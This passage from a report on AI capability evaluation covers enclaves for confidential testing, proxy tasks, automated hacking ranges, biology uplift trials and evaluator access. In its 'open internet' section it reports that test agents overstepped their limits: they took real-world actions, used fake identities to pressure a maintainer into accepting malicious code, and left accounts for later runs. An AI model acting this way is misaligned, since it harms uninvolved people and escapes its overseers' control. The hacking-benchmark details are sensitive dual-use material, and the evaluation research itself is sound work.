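The influenza search flagged 0.03% of the documents, or about 60. If 21% of those were relevant, it found about 13 of the roughly 23 relevant documents (13 ÷ 0.57) and missed about ten. Those misses matter because, as OpenMined notes, a large model can learn a subject from only a few documents. But the search was good enough for its aim, which was to determine whether the material was present. OpenMined suggests that searching by meaning instead of keywords would work better.

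In a real inspection the evaluator wouldn't know how many documents the search had missed, so it would have to measure the program's accuracy on other data beforehand. The evaluator in the pilot also had no proof that EleutherAI had searched the right dataset. A dishonest developer could run the program on a cleaned copy and truthfully report that it found nothing. The pilot protected the developer's data well but the evaluator's hardly at all, because the developer reads the program and learns what the evaluator is looking for. That could be a problem if the search terms came from a classified list.

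### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave protects both sides by encrypting a chip's working memory so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If the software is open, they can also check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed to. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave shuts down.

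Trask and colleagues turn this into a test as follows:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents an enclave and loads the agreed software.
2. Both check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
4. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it.

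The code may contain trade secrets, so either side can hide parts of it, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions do ordinary mathematics and can't send data anywhere. The reviewer can then tell that the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing exactly what it does.

OpenMined first tried an enclave with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024, using only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took just over a minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

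In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

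The pilot is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can accept this method, but the protection was incomplete. Gemini needed some of Google's proprietary code, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect everything or check it against the approved list. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user, but here the cloud company was also the developer that AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Running the test on a rival's or a government's cloud would give the evaluator a stronger guarantee.

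The extra computing cost is now low if engineers set up the system well. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, the loss was only about 1–3% in a good configuration but 30–40% with unmodified software, as Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found. To put that in money, take the $85 that one of AISI's long hacking runs cost, and assume that the price rises with computing time:

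$85 ÷ 0.97 ≈ $88, or $85 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $142

Neither price would stop a serious evaluator. Size is a bigger obstacle. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell thought it unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters (individual weights). Asad and Grunseid have since run one with 397 billion on a single machine with eight chips. But a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 2,000 gigabytes, and the machine's usable memory is about:

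8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes

The largest models therefore need several machines with encrypted links between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of those links or test whether the enclave was secure. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a model's design. The Gemini pilot used a single chip, and Trask and colleagues say larger clusters are their next step.

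Some methods rely on mathematics instead of special chips. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about a model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed used such proofs but protected only the developer, who could still see the whole test.

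Enclaves are much closer to practical use. In March 2026 the US government's CAISI agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)). Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Both would take even longer for a hacking test, because the model would have to communicate with a simulated network, and blocking outgoing messages is part of what makes an enclave safe.

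### Releasing only scores

With any of these methods, the parties can reduce the risk further by releasing as little as possible. *GUIGuard-Bench* publishes only overall results for its private questions and records the exact version of the data, prompts and code behind each result, so that someone with access could repeat the test. A data holder can also release indicators derived from its data, such as the list of warning signs that the NNSA gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier.

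Even totals can reveal more than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator reports that a model's attacks succeed 30% of the time on average across ten power plants. One operator withdraws, and the average for the other nine is 25%. Anyone can now work out the success rate at the missing plant:

10 × 30% − 9 × 25% = 75%

An attacker has just learned which plant to choose. Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend, prevents this by adding random noise to published results. If each average carried an independent random error of about 5 points, the error in the calculated figure for the missing plant would be:

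√((10 × 5)² + (9 × 5)²) ≈ 67 points

The averages would still be useful, but the figure for the single plant would be nearly worthless.

Developers can also exploit scores by requesting many and choosing which to report. Trask and colleagues cite a company that privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores vary independently by chance, with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will typically be about 6 points above the versions' true ability. On a dangerous-capability test, a developer might prefer to report the lowest score, which would be about 6 points too low. A host can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

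### What privacy technology leaves unsolved

These methods lower the risk of joining a test, but they don't give a data holder a reason to take part. AITE offers measurements in return, which would appeal to a hospital or laboratory that wants to know which model to use. A water company would learn how well a model can attack it, and might then have to pay for better defences.

An enclave also can't protect tacit knowledge until someone has turned it into questions or measurements, and that work was the expensive part of the virology test.

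Test items also become less useful over time. Under a contract, each new developer that receives the questions could leak them. If each test carried a 2% risk, the chance of at least one leak in 20 tests would be about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An enclave could make that risk much smaller, but models would still improve. AISI kept its Zero Energy network private, but it still became too easy within one generation of models.

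## What evaluators use when they cannot get the data

Evaluators who cannot get proprietary data have several other ways to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities. They can give the model a harmless version of the dangerous task, use software to build a network for it to attack, test it on real programs, run experiments with human participants, or connect the model to the open internet. These options suggest that missing data is not the main obstacle to testing.

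### Harmless stand-ins

A proxy task is a harmless task that substitutes for a dangerous one, so the evaluator doesn't need material that is hazardous, classified or illegal to use. In biology, the task may involve a safe organism that researchers handle in much the same way as a dangerous one, or it may test a skill that an attacker would need, such as working out why a common laboratory method has failed. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state and justify the assumptions that connect a proxy to the real danger.

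The main assumption is that performance on the proxy carries over to the real task. It fails if the proxy leaves out something difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes a proxy 80% of the time, and that the real task has two further steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The model would complete the real task only 20% of the time:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on the model's abilities. Evaluators can also predict how the model will do on other tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far the result applies beyond that set. Even tasks that look alike may require different abilities. In an example from Batalis's *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), a model can find errors added to published laboratory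 protocols, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

The best proxy depends on what the evaluator wants to show. An easier task that requires the same skills as the real one is useful for ruling out danger, because a model that fails it would probably fail the real task too. Evaluators who want to show that a model is dangerous need a proxy at least as hard as the real task, and such a proxy is more likely to be hazardous itself.

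Evaluators could check a proxy by giving it to scientists who lawfully work with the dangerous organism. If those scientists do no better than other biologists, the proxy probably misses whatever makes the work difficult. A government laboratory could also test several models on both the proxy and a restricted task, then publish only how closely the two sets of scores agree. Both checks need help from people with access to the dangerous material, but only once for each proxy.

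### Networks built by software

Hacking tests have a different shortage. Flawed programs are easy to download, but realistic networks take skilled people months to build. In August 2026, researchers from Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University described a system that builds them automatically. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, start with public collections of software that has known flaws, and AI agents do most of the rest:

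1. An agent attacks each flawed program and records what the attack requires and what the attacker can do afterwards, such as read files or run commands. This worked for 239 of 257 programs.
2. The system places the flaws in network templates and keeps only sequences in which each attack gives the attacker what the next one needs. It examined 23,789 proposals and kept 1,840 complete networks.
3. Another agent, with instructions for each separate attack, tries to carry out the whole sequence. It succeeded on 1,148 networks, which became the benchmark.

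The last step matters because a network can run properly and still be impossible to break into by the planned route. In a sample of 200 networks, 190 passed the basic checks, but the agent completed the attack on only 120. Without the full trial, the researchers would have accepted the other 70 with no proven solution.

Building and first testing each network took 16.2 minutes on average. Including the networks that failed, the time for each one in the benchmark was:

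1,840 × 16.2 ÷ 1,148 ≈ 26 minutes

This excludes the initial attacks on the individual programs and any retries, but it is still a tiny fraction of the five months AISI's Zero Energy range took. An independent audit of 150 networks found that the flaw still worked as intended in 146.

The researchers tested four models, giving each model one attempt per network under each set of conditions. Every attack has three stages, each on a different part of the network. For the first two columns of results, the model received a network plan, the names of the flaws and any passwords it needed. For the last column, it received only an address and a goal.

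| Model | Completed first stage | Completed all three | Completed all three without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that many runs that got into the network then failed to finish, from about a quarter for Kimi K3 to nearly half for GPT-5.6 Luna. They call this a "sustained-compromise gap". But their figures don't show that models find later stages especially hard. Kimi K3 completed the second stage in 64.2% of all runs, so its success rates on the second and third stages, counting only runs that got that far, were:

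64.2 ÷ 73.8 ≈ 87% and 55.7 ÷ 64.2 ≈ 87%

Both are higher than the 73.8% for the first stage, but the later stages aren't necessarily easier, because the runs that got past the first stage may have been on easier networks. Still, a model can lose a quarter of its runs this way simply because it has to succeed twice more.

The hints made a much larger difference. Part of the reason may be that the flaws are public, so a model that knows a flaw's name may remember how to exploit it. The results without hints are better evidence of how a model would do against an unfamiliar company.

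RangeFactory partly answers Ghanem's objection that automatic tools produce networks whose parts don't fit together, because each attack opens the way to the next. But it chooses the background machines separately from the route of the attack, so exploring them gives an attacker few useful clues. The extra machines still add some of the dull searching that Ghanem found missing from competition tasks. When the network grew from about 7 visible machines to about 50, Kimi K3's typical number of actions rose from 104 to 177, and its success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%.

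The 1,148 networks also contain only 287 different attacks, each placed in networks of four sizes, and every attack follows a single sequence of three stages. Even so, 287 attacks give a fairly precise score. For a success rate of 55.7%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if the attacks are independent, compared with about 16 points for ten runs on one of AISI's ranges.

A less obvious weakness is that DeepSeek V4-Pro, which built the networks, discarded any it couldn't solve. Every network in the benchmark therefore has a route that a mid-2026 model could follow with instructions. When Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks, it solved 12, so the benchmark probably excludes some of the hardest attacks, which evaluators need as models improve. But researchers can easily replace the networks by adding newly published flaws and building again.

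The same output could help attackers. The project also produced 5,541 detailed records of attacks, which the researchers suggest could be used to train future attack agents. They release the attack instructions and full records only for research, under controlled conditions.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Evaluators who lack a private collection of exploits can instead ask a model to find new flaws in programs that people already use. They don't have to build anything, and contamination is less of a problem because nobody has published the answers.

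In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported a test of this kind. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox's public code and found 22 security flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. It also found 90 less serious bugs. Anthropic then tested whether the model could turn flaws into working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both attacks worked only in a test version of Firefox with some protections removed. The model was evidently much better at finding flaws than at using them, which a count of flaws alone would not have shown.

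Results on real software can also persuade people who would doubt a benchmark. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic considered its later model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it could find serious flaws, and the announcement led the White House to reconsider its hands-off approach to AI.

This kind of test needs little computing power but takes up other people's time. Mozilla's engineers had to check the reports and write the fixes, and many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to do this work. Every flaw the evaluator finds is also an information hazard and has to be kept secret until a fix is available.

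The evaluator also loses the answer key. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so 22 discoveries could be most of them or very few. Two separate searches of the same version allow a rough estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second model found 30% of the first model's flaws. If it found 30% of all the flaws, the total is:

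15 ÷ 0.30 = 50

The first model would then have found 40% of the total. But this assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Both models will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. The method is therefore better for comparing models on the same program than for measuring how many flaws they miss.

### Experiments on people

Uplift studies produce their own data, so evaluators can run them without a data holder's records. That data could replace much of the missing information about where novices fail.

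In the main wet-laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the skills for making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to deliver genes.

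Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

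The researchers had decided in advance to count how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial did not find that AI helped, but its main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

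The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The researchers later combined results from all five tasks to get more information from the same people. They estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned analysis would give, because they chose to combine the tasks after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

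Some tacit knowledge that seldom appears in writing is evidently available on video. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

The trial is also a rare check on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on the VCT, but as METR (2026) notes, it was unclear whether a novice could use that ability in the lab. Participants had access to o3 and few of them finished, so its high score was a poor guide to whether beginners would succeed.

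AI helped much more in a study done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks, and outperformed experts on some of them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) considers these two studies the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory about AI and biosecurity with evidence. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

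A later reanalysis makes that distinction less clear. It is the main published follow-up to the Active Site trial, which nobody appears to have repeated with newer models. In November, SecureBio and RAND researchers went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to complete the task. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been about twice as high as it first seemed:

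12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%, but 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find a larger effect. The 41% is uncertain, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

This reanalysis resembles a cheaper way to keep a trial up to date. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes how researchers could identify where participants failed, find or write a test of the same skill, and run that test on every new model. A few expensive trials could then support many cheap tests. The trials would also show which proxies matter, so evaluators would not have to guess.

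Trials of this kind are slow. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of work, and the models were months out of date when the results appeared. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, the main barrier to running more trials is finding talented staff, especially to manage operations, rather than cost. It recommends a new trial every six months and warns that many important threats, including those involving expert attackers, will be much harder to study.

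Active Site supplied the laboratory, as uplift studies usually do, and had participants practise separate tasks instead of completing one continuous project, which made its trial easier than a real attack. But a determined attacker could spend longer than the trial's eight weeks and might be better at using AI than the participants were. GovAI considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

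Even a clear result would not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One simple reading is that only part of the present risk, f, would rise fivefold while the rest stayed the same:

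(1 − f) + 5f = 2, so f = 0.25

On that reading, people like the trial's participants account for about a quarter of the risk. The other three quarters would come from sources the trial doesn't measure, such as trained scientists or accidents. These are opinions, and no trial can supply the records needed to test them.

### The open internet

Real attackers can look things up and download tools. An evaluator who wants to match those conditions could try to copy everything a model might need, but connecting the model to the internet is much easier. AISI routinely gave models internet access in its hacking tests until July 2026.

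AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes what went wrong when AISI compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had turned on internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the test and took actions on the real internet that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

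AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages aren't reliable rates of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. This is also a problem for the test scores, since evaluators normally assume that each run is a fresh attempt.

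AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they did not break out of their test environment. Some of the instructions also contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. It is unclear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

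AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity started, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test while it ran. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after making three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists these as tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

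An internet connection costs almost nothing, but the incident shows that using one safely as a substitute for the data requires network controls, constant monitoring and people who can stop a run. Two months without the riskiest tests is also a long time when new models appear every few months. Developers may add conditions too. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards.

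Tighter controls also make a test somewhat less realistic. If an evaluator limits a model to a short list of approved sites, a low score may only mean that the model lacked a tool any attacker could download. The evaluator can check this by supplying the tool and rerunning the test, which is safer than giving the model access to the whole internet.

### What the scores can support

Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares AI evaluations to laboratory experiments. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may fail in an animal. The first experiment can still be good, but it would be a mistake to claim it showed more than it did. Batalis recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. On this view, evaluators should combine several kinds of tests instead of expecting one to settle whether a model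 is dangerous.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of the biological tests, raises a similar concern. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, focuses on how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

Substitutes are good enough to support many narrower claims. Work on Firefox provided strong evidence that a model could find serious new flaws, and it didn't require a private exploit collection. RangeFactory's networks are adequate for comparing how well models chain known attacks. A well-designed trial can measure how much AI helps novices with particular laboratory skills. For these purposes, evaluators are held back more by a lack of staff, time and safe facilities than by a lack of private data.

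Substitutes work less well when the missing fact concerns a particular place or a secret programme. An evaluator can't use a generic network to learn how a specific power station's safety system would respond, or use public physics to confirm that an answer about weapon design is correct. None of the substitutes shows how often security staff notice an intrusion, or how many people will attempt an attack in a given year.

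## Who can test what

Few organisations combine good domain data, early access to models, plenty of money and the freedom to publish. AISI can ask the National Cyber Security Centre which defences are realistic, but it keeps its networks private. A university team can publish its whole test, although it has to guess which defences are realistic.

Developers have the most money, and they now spend some of it on outside testing. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That would pay for many virologists and simulated networks, but it also gives Accenture a reason to please Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is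 funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

| Evaluator | Domain data | Access to models | Money | Independence from developers | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: OpenAI | Partners' unpublished results, logs of misuse | Complete, for its own models | Ample | None | Chooses what to reveal |
| Government institute: AISI | Advice from security agencies | Early versions, by agreement | Public budget | Strong, but it answers to ministers | Publishes scores, keeps its tests private |
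| Specialist nonprofit: SecureBio | Questions from experts it recruits | Some models before release | Developers' licence fees, government contracts | Partial | Publishes scores, keeps its questions private |
| Commercial contractor: Faculty | Experience from client work | Inside Anthropic, under contract | The developer's payments | Weak | Depends on the contract |
| Academic group: Fudan University | Public software and its own discoveries | Mostly released models | Usually small grants | Strong | Nearly complete |

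Developers come closest to having a regular supply of private data, since several laboratories have given OpenAI unpublished results. But developers also have the most to lose if a test suggests their model has dangerous capabilities.

### Matching tests to evaluators

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) proposes a way to decide which organisation should build which test, and compares four routes.

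| Route | Strengths | Weaknesses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute builds the test | Security, independence, classified information | High cost, and other evaluators gain no experience | The classified US hacking benchmark, though security agencies lead it |
| An institute works with contracted experts | Specialised skill, possible use of classified information | High cost, and coordination takes effort | AISI's networks, built with SpecterOps |
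| An outside group builds it with a grant | Replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability | Open Philanthropy's call for better tests |
| A developer builds it | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight | OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench |

In Thurnherr and colleagues' memo, the choice between routes depends on both the risk and the method. The criteria for the risk are how rare the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and whether the builder has good reason to prevent the harm. The criteria for the method are how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, how much skill in AI testing it takes, and how easily outsiders can verify the finished test. The memo refers to nine criteria but has separate headings for only these eight.

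A government applying the criteria would first rule out organisations that couldn't build the test. It would then ask which of the rest could build it fastest, which have interests that conflict with the public's, and whether officials would notice if the test didn't work.

Thurnherr and colleagues give three examples. They recommend that government institutes build a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For an uplift study that uses only unclassified biology, they recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that only involve prompting the model.

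Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overstating the need for security clearances, and the biology examples support that warning. Much of the work concerns abilities that are not sensitive, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method, and SecureBio's virology test used no classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues were less realistic in assuming that an uplift study would be relatively cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process. Active Site's trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

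The framework also has no criterion that covers whether a private data holder would cooperate, although Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data and expertise needed to build tests is in the private sector. Its eight criteria treat data mainly as a cost or a question of secrecy. For a test of attacks on waterworks, someone applying the criteria might correctly choose an industrial security firm, but the firm would still need permission from a utility to use that utility's controller programs.

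### Three levels of model access

Charnock and colleagues have proposed three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, for how much developers share with evaluators. Data holders have no agreed scale for how much they share.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read the model's reasoning, switch off filters, use versions without refusal training | Broad training topics, the model's tools, its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
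| AL2 | Also retrain it on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal calculations | Also detailed training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significantly more capable models. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

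The probabilities available at AL2 can reveal abilities that a model shows only rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a correct and dangerous answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 50 times still has a substantial chance of never seeing that answer:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the answer is short, an evaluator who can see the probabilities may be able to measure the 2% directly, without relying on luck.

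Most evaluators had much less access than this when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator appeared to have piloted full access to the internals of a closed model. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks by using controlled connections and confidentiality agreements.

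More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a hidden backdoor, even with a full description of the training data. Deeper access also takes time to use, so it helps little in a one-week test. But a long test is also a problem, because the developer may change the model before release.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed promises about outside evaluation. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if the developer looks early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty.

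Evaluators are supposed to get "appropriate" access. The Code lists three standards that could meet this requirement: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but note that the Code's wording leaves room for disagreement.

After a model's release, signatories must give outside evaluators access to its reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get similar access before release. Where relevant, the evaluation team should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the document describing the model's intended behaviour, and earlier test results. Evaluators also need to check whether safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

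The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator could matter most in specialised fields. Far fewer companies can judge an attack on a water-treatment plant than can test a chatbot. Fields with scarce data will also have few people qualified to test in them, so the exception is most likely to apply where independent checks are hardest to replace.

### Good data or a good model

SecureBio has excellent questions, but developers decide which version of a model it can test. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score, which works if they are about as difficult as the rest. If the model refuses mainly the most hazardous questions, the score is a poor measure of the abilities that matter most. SecureBio avoided this problem when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could rebuild biological tools, because it had access to a version without refusal training.

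The RangeFactory researchers had the opposite problem. Two of the models they tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, have open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect and retrain them. The researchers could therefore have had more access to these two models than most evaluators get to a closed model. But all the flaws in their networks were public, and the models may have remembered how to exploit some of them.

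These problems can push scores in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can truly complete 60% of a set of tasks. An evaluator with private tasks tests a version that refuses half of them at random, and counts refusals as failures. Another evaluator tests the unrestricted model on public tasks, half of which it has memorised. Their scores are:

0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%

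If the developer had promised extra safeguards at 50%, only the evaluator with public tasks would trigger them, partly because of the leak.

Better access to the model would fix the 30% score completely, since the evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse. It could also help with the 80% score if it let the evaluator search the training data and discard the leaked tasks.

### METR at Anthropic

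Several developers gave outsiders much deeper access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

In October, Anthropic let six METR staff work in its offices. They have company laptops and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

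METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can demand redactions within agreed categories and decides what belongs in each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

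A report from November illustrates how much redactions can matter. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a capability that some developers treat as dangerous. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

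METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

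Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. Redaction on this scale is also avoidable. In its report on the four developers earlier in the year, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except in the cases it marked.

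### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

| Assessor | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Six people for four months, on whether models undermine oversight |
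| METR | Versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only this training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their reasoning and selected internal tests | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any extra access |
| Goodfire | Access to study models' internal workings | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes two limits on what Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the assessors may still explain publicly how the conditions limited their work.

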